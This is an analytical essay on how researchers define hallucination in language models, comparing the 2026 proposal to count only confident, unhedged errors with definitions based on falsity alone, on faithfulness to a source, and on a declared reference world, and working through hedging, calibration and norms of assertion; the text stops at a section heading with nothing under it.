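# Hallucination as Confident Error: What the Definition Says and What It Changes

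## What hallucination has meant in AI

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" commonly means text generated by a language model that is fluent and plausible but false or unsupported. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs that learn statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and use them to generate new text. Researchers agree far more on whether these models hallucinate than on what counts as a hallucination. Many definitions include every false statement a model makes. A narrower one, which Yona, Geva and Matias defended in May 2026 and Kim and co-authors in October 2026, includes only the *confident error*, an incorrect claim stated without a qualification that would warn the reader.

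In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular language models for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author and an OpenAI researcher. None of the models searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon University, 2002. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and Kalai finished it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. All three titles and years were wrong, only ChatGPT gave the right university, and the excerpts printed in the paper contain no sign of doubt.

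Now suppose that ChatGPT had answered: "I think it was 'Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning', but I am not sure." The title is still wrong, but the reader now has a reason to check it. If a hallucination is any false claim, both answers are hallucinations, and the remedies are to supply the true title, through more training or a search, or to withhold the false one. If a hallucination is a confident error, the second answer is not one, and the change of wording has removed a hallucination without adding any knowledge. Critics can fairly ask whether this fixes the problem or only renames it.

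### From unfaithful text to confident falsehood

Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, follows earlier scholars in tracing the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where image generators produced distorted or invented objects. Language researchers then applied it to tasks in which a model works from a source text, mainly translation and summarisation. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the field, Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe the typical failures. A translation can be grammatical and still convey a meaning that the original lacks. A summary that paraphrases is more at risk than one that copies whole sentences, because paraphrasing can introduce false information.

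Hallucination in this sense depends on whether a source supports a text, not on whether the text is true. Šekrst cites a definition by Dziri and co-authors that counts a response as a hallucination whenever it cannot be fully verified from its source, even if parts of it are true. That definition extends to opinions and emotions, and she adds the example of Bing's chatbot, which declared its love for a *New York Times* columnist. Confidence has no obvious role in this definition, because a summary that puts "perhaps" in front of an unsupported date still contains a date that the source lacks.

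Open-ended chatbots had no source text to check their answers against, and the word came to mean false claims about the world. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) treats "knowledge hallucination" as an already well-known problem in chatbots that models could reduce substantially by looking up documents before replying. In July of the same year, Facebook AI (2021), the research arm of the company now called Meta, announced its chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 and added confidence to the definition. It said older models "hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they "confidently state information that isn't correct".

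The phrase "confident statements that are not true" seems to date from 2022, though it is often quoted as Meta's wording from 2021. Wikipedia's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, in a version from May 2023, attributes it to Meta's warning about BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. A reader's comment under Language Log's *Eliza reborn?* (2022), a blog post about that chatbot, is consistent with the later date. The reader was referring to the BlenderBot FAQ and objected that the proper word for people who confidently say untrue things is "confabulation". This is thin evidence for the date, but the substance doesn't depend on it, since the 2021 announcement makes the same point in other words.

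Facebook AI's definition of hallucination included confidence, but its measurement apparently did not. The company reported that BlenderBot 2.0 had reduced hallucinations from 9.1 to 3.0 percent. The project's own page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, lists the same two figures in a column headed "Factually Incorrect (%)". (The 3.0 percent figure is for the setting in which the chatbot searched the internet; when it could switch between searching, consulting its stored memory and doing neither, the figure was 6.0 percent.) Nothing in that heading suggests that the human raters considered confidence, so they presumably counted a hedged falsehood the same as a confident one.

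OpenAI's 2025 paper has a similar gap. Kalai and colleagues open by observing that language models produce "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", which they call hallucinations. In their discussion section they leave out overconfidence and call a hallucination "a plausible falsehood". Their formal analysis divides plausible responses into valid ones and errors. They concede that it does not distinguish degrees of uncertainty, so the hedged guess at the dissertation title has no clear place in it. Yet their goal for the later stages of training is again a model that does not output confident falsehoods.

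Other authors also disagree about whether confidence is part of the definition. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, uses "a confident falsehood" for a February 2025 error in which Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Šekrst defines hallucinations as false outputs "presented as reliable information", which implies a confident presentation. Alansari and Luqman require only that the content be fluent and either inaccurate or unsupported. Confidence was part of some definitions by July 2021, nearly five years before the first of the 2026 proposals, usually as an adjective in an opening sentence. The proposals are new to the extent that they use confidence to decide which errors count as hallucinations.

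### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Work on summarisation also produced two terms that are still widely used but no longer have a single meaning. In the older usage, an *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, while an *extrinsic* one adds something that cannot be verified from the source. Šekrst repeats two examples from a survey by Ji and co-authors. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the article does not mention any, the addition is extrinsic whether or not the trials have begun.

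Kalai and colleagues keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but change what the output is compared with. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the string contains only one. They call a hallucination extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality, as the invented dissertation titles do. Extrinsic hallucinations in this sense are factual errors, whereas extrinsic claims in the older sense may well be true.

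One paper can mix the two usages. Alansari and Luqman state the older definitions, but their example of intrinsic hallucination is a model saying that Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. That answer contradicts a reference answer, not a document in the prompt, so it is extrinsic in Kalai and colleagues' usage. Alansari and Luqman's extrinsic example is a correct answer that adds that the author completed the manuscript in 1797. They allow that this addition may be true, and if it is, it isn't a hallucination under a definition that requires falsehood. A reader who compares "extrinsic hallucination rates" from two papers therefore needs to check which sense each paper uses. Neither sense depends on confidence, because both are defined by how the content compares with a reference, regardless of the wording around it.

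### Hedges, abstentions and two kinds of confidence

Separating confident errors from other wrong answers requires terms for what a model can do instead. A *hedge* is wording that lowers the commitment behind a claim while still making it, as in "I think the title was 'Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning', but I am not sure." An *abstention* declines to answer ("I don't know") and, unlike a hedge, gives the reader no candidate answer. A model can also make a vaguer claim with full commitment. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model asked for a date can answer "Sometime in autumn" instead of bluffing with "September 30".

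A hedge can also state a numerical confidence that is accurate but useless to the reader. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

"Confidence" can describe a model's behaviour or its wording, and the two may not match. *Intrinsic confidence* is how consistently a model gives compatible answers when someone samples the same question repeatedly. The answers can vary because chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness. This term is unrelated to intrinsic hallucination. *Expressed confidence* is how likely a reader would judge a claim to be true from its wording alone. "It was 3 July" expresses much more confidence than "it may have been 3 July".

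A model's expressed confidence can differ from its intrinsic confidence, as one small trial shows. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to give just the day and month, and only if it knew them. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Such inconsistent answers indicate very low intrinsic confidence, but each answer on its own expresses no doubt. The required format ruled out hedging, so the trial cannot show whether the model would have hedged if allowed to, but the model could have abstained and never did. *Faithful uncertainty* is the opposite condition, in which expressed confidence matches intrinsic confidence for each claim.

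A model can have high intrinsic confidence in a wrong answer. In the letter-counting example, the answers were always 2 or 3, which made them more consistent than the birthdays, but all of them were wrong. If a model answered 3 in all ten trials and stated it without hedging, its wording would match its behaviour perfectly, but the answer would still be wrong. Alansari and Luqman raise the same problem with methods that use a model's uncertainty to detect hallucinations, which often fail when the model is highly confident in an incorrect response.

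### Calibration and discrimination

Two further terms describe a model's confidence over many answers. *Calibration* is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The standard example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she forecast a 70 percent chance, and likewise at every other level. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The forecaster discriminates well if she gave rainy days a higher chance of rain than dry days, whatever the exact numbers.

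A calibrated model can't necessarily tell its good answers from its bad ones. For example, two imaginary models, A and B, each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A gives every answer 60% confidence, while Model B gives half of its answers 90% and the other half 30%.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
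| B | 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, since their stated confidence equals the share of right answers at every level. But A's confidence is the same for its 60 right answers and its 40 wrong ones, so it doesn't help a reader decide which to check. The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Every such pair of A's answers is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. B's is about 0.81, and a perfect score is 1.

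A model can also rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be far too confident in its errors. If it assigns 99 percent confidence to every right answer and 98 percent to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1.

Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example of calibration without knowledge. A model that assigns the same probability to every possible string has learned nothing about language, but it still satisfies the weak calibration condition in their proofs.

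Discrimination matters most when a model has to decide when to abstain. If B abstains wherever its confidence is 30 percent, it avoids 35 of its 40 errors but loses 15 of its 60 correct answers. That loss of a quarter of its correct answers is the *utility cost* of the policy. Model A cannot abstain selectively, because any cut-off either keeps all of its answers or discards them all. To abstain in the right places, a model would need to locate its *knowledge boundary*, the line between what it can answer correctly from its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and what it cannot, and calibration alone does not enable it to do so.

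All these terms are easiest to apply to factual questions with a checkable answer, such as a birthday or a dissertation title, and one can test the idea of hallucination as confident error mainly on such questions. Elsewhere it can be unclear what counts as an error. A biography can contain dozens of claims, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that degrees of hallucination would then be more natural than a single verdict. They also describe a user who asks about phones, means landlines, and receives an answer about mobile phones; nothing in the question or the answer shows the mistake. A user who asks for a short story may want it to include confident falsehoods.

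## What the confident-error definition says, clause by clause

The two 2026 statements of the definition broadly agree but differ on how much of a warning keeps an error from being a hallucination. In May, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) proposed treating hallucinations as confident errors, meaning "incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification", in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They called an error with appropriate hedging "a hypothesis offered for consideration". In October, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) defined hallucination as "confident incorrectness" in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* and called a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty.

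The two groups had different reasons for defining hallucination as confident error. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models cannot separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain only on the wrong ones, and they want models to hedge uncertain answers rather than withhold them. Kim and colleagues are mainly concerned with measurement. They argue that plausibility, which older definitions often require, excludes almost nothing now that nearly all model output is fluent. They use confidence instead because a falsehood stated without hedging gives the reader no cue to check it.

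Both statements have three parts: the content is incorrect, the model asserts it, and the model does not qualify it appropriately.

### Incorrect content, delivered as an assertion

Both groups make incorrectness easy to judge by restricting the questions. Yona and colleagues consider short factual questions with a clear answer, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. They focus on models that cannot look anything up, and they set aside long texts, contested claims and reasoning errors. They also set aside outputs that contradict a source text, such as inaccurate summaries, the original case of hallucination in language research. Kim and colleagues also use questions with short, unambiguous reference answers.

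A hedge complicates the test because it can change the claim. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020), a handbook chapter on the philosophy of hedging, gives the example "Jane probably left the party". If someone has asked who *probably* left, the sentence is about a probability, and a listener who replies "That's false" means that her leaving was improbable. If someone has asked who left, the sentence is about Jane's leaving, and "probably" lowers the speaker's commitment to it. "The title was probably 'Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning'" has the same two readings. On the first reading, it could be a true statement about the evidence even though the title is wrong. A grader therefore has to check the title itself, because otherwise a hedged error would not count as an error.

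Neither 2026 paper discusses assertion as a separate condition, but both definitions require it. To assert something is to commit to its truth, usually in a plain declarative sentence. Novelists write such sentences without that commitment, and Yona and colleagues exclude creative writing from their proposal.

Whether an answer counts as "confident" can also depend partly on the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday, they told it to respond only if it knew, so a bare date amounted to a claim to know. In one prompt, adapted from the question-answering benchmark SimpleQA, Kim and colleagues asked for the model's "best guess" and a confidence score, so a bare title in reply is a guess. Another of their prompts ends "Output only the answer", which leaves no room for a hedge.

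### Four standards for "appropriate"

Benton and van Elswyk distinguish hedges that report a weak attitude ("I think", "I suspect") from hedges that point to weak evidence ("reportedly", "perhaps"). An adverb like "frankly" qualifies a sentence without hedging it. These distinctions don't determine when a hedge is appropriate, and there are at least four possible standards for that.

Kim and colleagues count any explicit expression of uncertainty as a hedge, including both abstentions and low-confidence answers that begin "I am not sure but maybe". This standard is easy to apply because it requires only the text of the answer, but it ignores the strength of the hedge, so "I could be wrong, but I doubt it" counts the same as "this is a wild guess".

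Their labelling procedure departs from this standard. In an appendix, they count a response as uncertain only if it refuses to answer or gives a confidence score of zero, so a hedged title with a score of 40 percent would count as confident. They also label each question rather than each answer, after trying several phrasings. If a model hedges a wrong title but gives the right one when they rephrase the question, they label the question a hallucination. They can also label a question as expressed uncertainty when the model states a wrong title without hedging, as long as no phrasing produces the right title and at least one produces "I don't know".

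Yona and colleagues develop the *faithful standard*, under which a hedge has to match the model's intrinsic confidence in the answer it qualifies. They argue that this is feasible because it depends only on the model's internal state. A model with an intrinsic confidence of 0.6 has to express 0.6, whether or not 60 percent of such answers are true. They also want the hedge to reflect the reason for the uncertainty, since "It depends on what you meant by X" calls for a different response from the user than "I do not recall X".

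A reader would probably prefer an *accuracy standard*, under which the hedge matches the real chance that the answer is right. But a single answer is either right or wrong, so its "chance" has to come from a group of comparable answers. If the group is everything the model says, the model can meet the standard by attaching the same hedge to every answer. If the group is narrower, such as obscure dissertation titles that the model repeats consistently, the chance is more informative. If each answer is its own group, the chance is always 0 or 100 percent, and only a model that could perfectly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would meet the standard. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can get close to that.

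Finally, a *stakes standard* would require a stronger hedge when the reader has more to lose. Neither 2026 paper adopts it, but philosophers have defended similar ideas about unhedged assertion. In *Certainty and Assertion*, Vollet argues that proper assertion requires certainty, and that what counts as certain varies with context. Benton and van Elswyk describe Sanford Goldberg's related view that assertion requires knowledge by default, but that the requirement can change with the participants' interests and need for information. A chatbot often has no information about the stakes, and the same words could meet the standard for one reader but not for another.

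### Eight answers to one question

The question about Adam Kalai's dissertation shows how much these standards differ. Suppose eight models answer it for an editor compiling a bibliography. She will print a title if she thinks it is at least 95 percent likely to be right, and she can consult a library if an answer gives her reason to. Suppose also that readers take a flat statement as about 95 percent likely to be right, and "I think it was X, but I am not sure" as about 50 percent likely.

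In the table below, "Probabilistic…" is the real title and "Boosting…" is the wrong one. Intrinsic confidence is the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer. The track record is the share of the model's comparable answers that are right.

| Case | Answer | Intrinsic confidence | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident truth | "It was 'Probabilistic…'." | 95% | 95% |
| Lucky unhedged guess | "It was 'Probabilistic…'." | 10% | 10% |
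| Hedged error | "I think it was 'Boosting…', but I am not sure." | 50% | 50% |
| Consistently held error | "It was 'Boosting…'." | 95% | 60% |
| Blanket disclaimer | "It was 'Boosting…'. I can make mistakes." (The model adds the second sentence to every answer.) | 20% | 20% |
| Over-hedged truth | "It may have been 'Probabilistic…', but I am really not sure." | 95% | 95% |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | no title given | no title given |
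| Invented citation with a hedge | "I think it was 'Boosting…', but I am not sure. The university catalogue lists it." (No such entry exists.) | 50% for the title, 10% for the entry | 50% for the title, 10% for the entry |

In the results table below, "Yes" means the answer is suitably qualified under the standard. An answer marked "No" is a hallucination only if it also contains a false claim.

| Case | True or false | Any hedge | Faithful | Accuracy | Stakes |
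|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident truth | True | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky unhedged guess | True | No | No | No | No |
| Hedged error | False | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistently held error | False | No: hallucination | Yes | No: hallucination | No: hallucination |
| Blanket disclaimer | False | Yes | No: hallucination | No: hallucination | No: hallucination |
| Over-hedged truth | True | Yes | No | No | Yes |
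| Abstention | No claim about the title | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Invented citation with a hedge | False | Yes | No: hallucination | No: hallucination | No: hallucination |

The hedged error is the only false answer that passes all four standards. An ordinary bluff, a wrong title that the model states flatly but would change on the next attempt, would fail all four. The standards disagree about the other three false answers.

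The blanket disclaimer passes the any-hedge standard on a literal reading, because the response includes a statement that the model can be wrong. The invented citation passes because Kim and colleagues' definition applies to the whole response, which contains a hedge. Yona and colleagues assess each assertion separately, and the hedge covers the title but not the catalogue entry, which is stated as fact. The false entry also weakens the hedge, since an editor who believes the catalogue lists the title has less reason to look it up.

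Two results depend on the numbers. If the model with the consistently held error had been right 95 percent of the time, its unhedged wording would be accurate, and the wrong title would be among the 5 percent of answers expected to be wrong. If the reader were only mildly curious about the title, an unhedged answer with a 60 percent chance of being right might be good enough.

Abstaining can mislead more than the table suggests. "I don't know" makes no claim about the title, but it implies that the model lacks the answer, which is misleading if the model would have given the right title in 95 percent of samples. Yona and colleagues use "hallucinated uncertainty" for the result of training a model to disclaim facts it has learned. This use of "hallucinated" goes beyond their own definition, because the user receives no incorrect fact about the world.

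### The honest mistake

Consistently held errors create a tension in Yona and colleagues' paper. They define a hallucination as an error without appropriate qualification, and the only standard of appropriateness they develop is faithfulness. A model that gives the same wrong title in nearly every sample and states it flatly meets that standard, so its error isn't a hallucination under their definition. Yet they write that "a confident error remains an hallucination (albeit a faithful one)". Elsewhere they call errors of this kind "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

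One solution is to keep faithfulness as the test and stop calling honest mistakes hallucinations. A perfectly faithful model would then never hallucinate, however many falsehoods it stated. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai in three attempts. If further training made it answer 3 July every time, its unhedged wording would become faithful and its answers would no longer count as hallucinations, but the model would be no better informed and the user would find the error harder to detect. This is plausible, because Yona and colleagues report that standard alignment training tends to concentrate a model's answers and make it more overconfident.

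Another option is to use the accuracy standard, under which a consistently held error would be a hallucination if the model's consistent answers were less reliable than its wording suggested. Repeating one wrong birthday would not exempt the error, because repetition doesn't make a model's answers more accurate. But the main attraction of faithfulness is that a model can achieve it without any access to the truth, and the accuracy standard gives that up.

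The text is best read as using "hallucination" to describe what the reader receives, a false claim with no warning, and "faithful" to describe how the claim relates to the model's own state. A false claim stated without hedging is then always a hallucination, and an honest mistake is a faithful one, so both of the paper's labels can stand. This reading narrows the claim by Yona and colleagues that faithful uncertainty directly mitigates hallucinations. Faithful uncertainty would mitigate only those about which the model is unsure, and removing the rest would take more knowledge or an outside check.

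### What a flat statement commits a speaker to

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about people, namely when a speaker may properly state something without hedging. Timothy Williamson's answer, the *knowledge norm*, is that one must assert something only if one knows it. Benton and van Elswyk think the case for this norm is strong, though short of a consensus. Some of the evidence comes from hedges. "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds self-defeating, whereas "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" is fine. "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" is odd, because someone who knows has no need to hedge. *Hedging in discourse*, by van Elswyk, explains this pattern by proposing that a plain declarative sentence signals by default that the speaker knows what it states, and that a hedge replaces that signal with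 a weaker one.

Rival norms of assertion require the claim to be true, or require the speaker to believe it, to believe it reasonably, or to be certain of it. Some philosophers hold that a speaker may sometimes assert what she considers less likely than not. If they are right, a speaker who makes an unhedged claim commits herself to less than the 2026 papers assume, and an unhedged error misleads less.

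The norms also differ on honest mistakes. A sincere, consistent falsehood satisfies the belief norm but breaks both the truth norm and the knowledge norm, since nobody can know something false. The faithful standard resembles the belief norm, but calling an honest mistake a hallucination fits a norm that requires truth. A defender of the knowledge norm can add that a speaker may break a rule without deserving blame, which is roughly what people usually mean by "honest mistake".

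Researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs, so it is less clear which of these norms apply to them. Yona and colleagues put "believes" in quotation marks when describing a model's internal state. A truth norm applies either way, because it depends on whether the output matches the world, but a belief or knowledge norm applies directly only to something that can believe or know.

The part of the theory about readers applies more easily to chatbots. A chatbot writes ordinary English, and its readers are used to taking a plain statement as a sign that someone knows it to be true. They may give that sign less weight when they know a machine wrote the sentence, but it would take experiments to find out how much less.

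A person who says "I think" reports a state of mind. For a model, Yona and colleagues instead define uncertainty as a tendency to give conflicting answers, which anyone who can sample the model repeatedly can check without deciding whether it has a mind. But readers will probably take "I am sure" as a statement about how likely the claim is to be true rather than about repeated sampling, and Yona and colleagues measure expressed confidence the same way. Their standard of faithfulness therefore compares a reader's estimate of truth with how consistent the model's answers are. A faithful answer gives the reader a good estimate only to the extent that the model's consistency tracks its accuracy.

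Responsibility is the hardest part of assertion to apply to a chatbot. Williamson holds that a speaker who asserts something becomes responsible for its truth, and meets that responsibility by knowing it. Benton and van Elswyk explain hedging in the same terms: a speaker who presents herself as only thinking something has less to answer for. It is hard to see what a chatbot would have to answer for. If anybody is responsible for the wrong title, it is presumably the developer, or the editor who prints it. Other theories treat assertion as a commitment to defend a claim if challenged. A model can produce a defence on request, but it could invent the defence too, like the catalogue entry.

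### Why the claim has to be false

A model that guesses the right title and one that guesses wrong both answer without good grounds and without warning the editor. Both answers violate the knowledge norm, because even a lucky guess is not knowledge. Yona and colleagues' measure of faithfulness also treats them alike, since it scores only the gap between wording and intrinsic confidence. Falsity is therefore part of their definition of "hallucination" but not of the goal they set for models.

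There are practical reasons to keep the definition limited to errors. The editor who receives a lucky guess prints the right title and is not harmed. Errors are also easier to count than lucky guesses, because a grader can compare one answer with a reference but has to sample the model many times to find out whether a right answer was luck. People also usually use "hallucination" to mean a false statement, although the older sense of the word, which concerned support from a source text, did apply to some true statements.

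Requiring falsity has a drawback, however, because the hallucination rate then depends partly on how easy it is to guess right. A model that has learned nothing useful and states every guess without hedging would make about 50 confident errors on 100 true-or-false questions and nearly 100 on 100 birthdays. The model guesses the same way in both cases, and only the number of possible answers differs. Kim and colleagues' labels have a similar drawback. If a model gets the original question right, they classify the question as free of hallucination, even if the model would fail on every rephrasing.

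The any-hedge standard needs the falsity requirement, because without it every plain true statement would be a hallucination. Under the faithful or accuracy standard, one could drop the requirement and define a broader fault, the unwarranted flat statement, which would include lucky guesses and bluffs. A sensible compromise is to keep "hallucination" for the false statements and report those that are true by luck separately, because a model that is often right by luck on one set of questions is likely to be wrong on the next.

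### Hedging as a licence to be wrong

If a hedge turns a hallucination into a hypothesis, a developer could eliminate hallucinations by adding "I may be wrong" to every answer. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* gives this worry some support. It argues that a hedge changes what the hearer is entitled to believe and also reduces the speaker's responsibility. This is fair when the speaker hedges only where she has doubts, but a speaker who hedges everything also reduces her responsibility for claims she doesn't doubt.

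Yona and colleagues reply that uniform hedging is uninformative. If a model hedges every title in the same words, the editor learns that any of them might be wrong, but not which ones to check. Model A from the calibration example would leave her in that position. Model B gets no more answers right than A, but it could hedge only its low-confidence half, which contains most of its errors, and she could check just those answers.

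This reply succeeds only if the definition requires the hedge to fit the particular answer. Under the any-hedge standard, a model that hedges everything has a hallucination rate of zero. That result conflicts with Kim and colleagues' reason for caring about confidence, since readers can't use a cue to check that comes with every answer to decide which answers to check. Even the faithful standard doesn't exclude uniform hedging completely. If a model attaches "I am 60 percent sure" to every answer, the hedge will match its intrinsic confidence whenever that happens to be 60 percent, and errors in those answers won't count as hallucinations. A test of a single answer can't show whether a hedge is informative, because that depends on the pattern across many answers.

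The philosophical debate offers another reply to the objection. Benton and van Elswyk ask whether a hedged assertion is an assertion at all. Goldberg suggested to them that it might be one "by courtesy", from a speaker who falls short of the required standard but is helpful enough to admit it. They answer that announcing a breach of a rule does not excuse it. By that reasoning, a hedged wrong title is still a fault if it is an assertion, which gives some support to the broader definition that counts every error. But a hedged claim may be a different act, such as a guess or a conjecture, which requires only that the speaker be in the position the hedge reports. Benton and van Elswyk regard this as one workable view, though it may require a separate kind of act for every degree of confidence.

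The second view suits the confident-error definition better, and under it hedging excuses less than the objection supposes. Someone who says "I think so, but I am not sure" when she has no doubt misrepresents herself. A model that hedges by rote misrepresents its state in much the same way. Hedges that vary for the wrong reason are a harder case. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name. Those hedges would carry some information, because models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, but they would not reflect the model's confidence in the specific answer.

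A model can also hedge faithfully on a claim that was not worth making. Yona and colleagues use the example of answers with a 60 percent chance of being right, where abstaining on 100 questions would lose 60 correct answers to avoid 40 errors. If the chance were 5 percent, a model that hedged would offer 5 correct titles and 95 wrong ones. If it described each as a long shot, none of the 95 would be a hallucination under any of the four standards. "I don't know" would be a better answer for an editor who had to verify all 100 titles, but neither 2026 paper sets a level of confidence below which a model should stop offering candidates.

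## Rival definitions and how often researchers use each

The confident-error definition excludes the hedged wrong title because it carries a warning, and the lucky guess because it is true. Most rival definitions count at least one of them as a hallucination. Some compare an answer with a reference, such as a document or the facts. Others are based on how the model arrived at the answer, or on how the answer could affect the reader.

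### Comparing the answer with a reference

The simplest rival definition counts any false claim as a hallucination, however the model words it. Under this definition, the hedged title is a hallucination and the lucky guess is not. A grader needs only the answer and a reference, and doesn't have to decide whether "I believe" is a real hedge or a habit of speech. Developers also can't lower the hallucination rate by rewording answers. And if the editor's assistant copies the hedged title into a spreadsheet without the "I think", the bibliography ends up with the same false title as if the model had bluffed.

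The drawback is that a model gets no credit for replacing bluffs with honest guesses. "Error" can also be defined too broadly. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, criticises a 2024 proof by Z. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli in which any departure from a single correct answer is a hallucination. Taken literally, that definition includes "I don't know", which Xu (2025) thinks is not simply a wrong answer.

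A second rival defines hallucination as output that is unfaithful to a given source. Summaries show why researchers still use this definition, and the confident-error definition handles them worst. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) invent a news article in which a company called TechCorp reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary says that TechCorp exceeded expectations. Suppose it had said "TechCorp appears to have exceeded expectations". The article makes the result clear, so there was nothing to be unsure about, and the reader wanted a summary to avoid reading the article. A source-based definition counts both versions as hallucinations. Kim and colleagues' definition would not count the hedged one, and Yona and colleagues leave such cases out of their proposal.

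*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) concludes that hallucinations in summaries and translations are relatively easy to detect because the source provides the evidence.

The source-based definition is stricter about lucky guesses than the confident-error definition, because a true addition still counts as a hallucination if the document lacks it. Cao, Dong and Cheung titled their 2022 paper on summaries *Hallucinated but Factual!*, which would be a contradiction if hallucinations had to be false. The strictness makes sense for a contract or a patient's notes, where the reader wants to know what the document says. But we can't use the definition to classify an answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation without a document to compare it with.

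The same answer can also be a hallucination under one of the two reference-based definitions and correct under the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, followed by a question about where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on factual questions might call it correct.

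Their solution is to make every evaluation declare its reference. They define hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that the user can observe, and they break the definition into parts. A *reference world model*, W, specifies what is true for the task: its possible states, the history so far and the rules. A *view function*, V, picks out the part of W relevant to the task and, in their examples, what the model can see of it. A *conflict policy*, P, says which source wins when two disagree. A *truth function*, T, then labels each claim true, false or unknown. If C(y) is the set of claims in an answer y to an input x, then y hallucinates exactly when

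there is a claim c in C(y) for which T(x, c) = false, given W and P.

For the TechCorp summary, W is the article, and nothing outside the article can override it. In another example from the paper, a model answers from memory that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Here W is the official record, which lists Jon Fosse as the winner and is not in the model's input.

The framework also covers AI agents that act on web pages, a case the confident-error definition handles poorly. Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to click "Submit" on a page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a nonexistent submit button. This implies a false claim about the page, but a click has no words that could be hedged.

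On hedged answers, the framework is fairly close to the confident-error definition. Liu and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and they place the second outside their framework unless the model gives a number, as in "X is 70% likely to be true". "I think it was 'Boosting…', but I am not sure" is therefore neither a hallucination nor a success. Numerical hedges, like the accuracy standard, can only be tested on a group of comparable answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hedged claims may need rules of their own. The lucky guess is not a hallucination, because T labels it true.

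Their account of bluffing is less consistent. They say hallucination means having a wrong picture of the world, and they separate it from "incentive or reward errors", in which a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident anyway. That would exclude the ordinary bluff, the case the confident-error definition was designed for. Yet the formula counts a bluff as a hallucination because the claim is false, and elsewhere they write that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. The formula is the better guide because it needs only the model's output, and nobody can tell from a wrong title whether the model "knew" it was unsure.

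The framework also doesn't cover every earlier definition, though its title implies that it does. In one example, a model is asked about Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and adds that two million people live there. Liu and colleagues label this claim "unknown", so it isn't a hallucination under their definition, which counts only false claims. Under the older source-based definition, it would be an extrinsic hallucination because the retrieved document doesn't mention a population. An evaluator could get the older result by adopting a policy of treating unsupported claims as false, but would have to state that policy.

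Liu and colleagues also argue against treating hallucination as mainly a problem of calibration. If an agent's picture of a web page lacks the "Submit" button, good calibration may lead it to say it is unsure how to proceed, but the task still fails. They are right, and this is a reason to want more than good hedging. But it isn't an objection to the confident-error definition, since they concede that the agent has avoided a hallucinated assertion.

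The proposal by Liu and colleagues remains useful because it exposes choices that evaluators usually leave unstated. In chess, a program can check a claim that White can capture Black's queen in one move, so labelling the claim as a hallucination or not requires no human judgement. For open questions no complete W exists, and they recommend a bounded substitute such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. A "hallucination" is then a conflict with that copy, which may itself be wrong.

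### Asking how the model arrived at the answer

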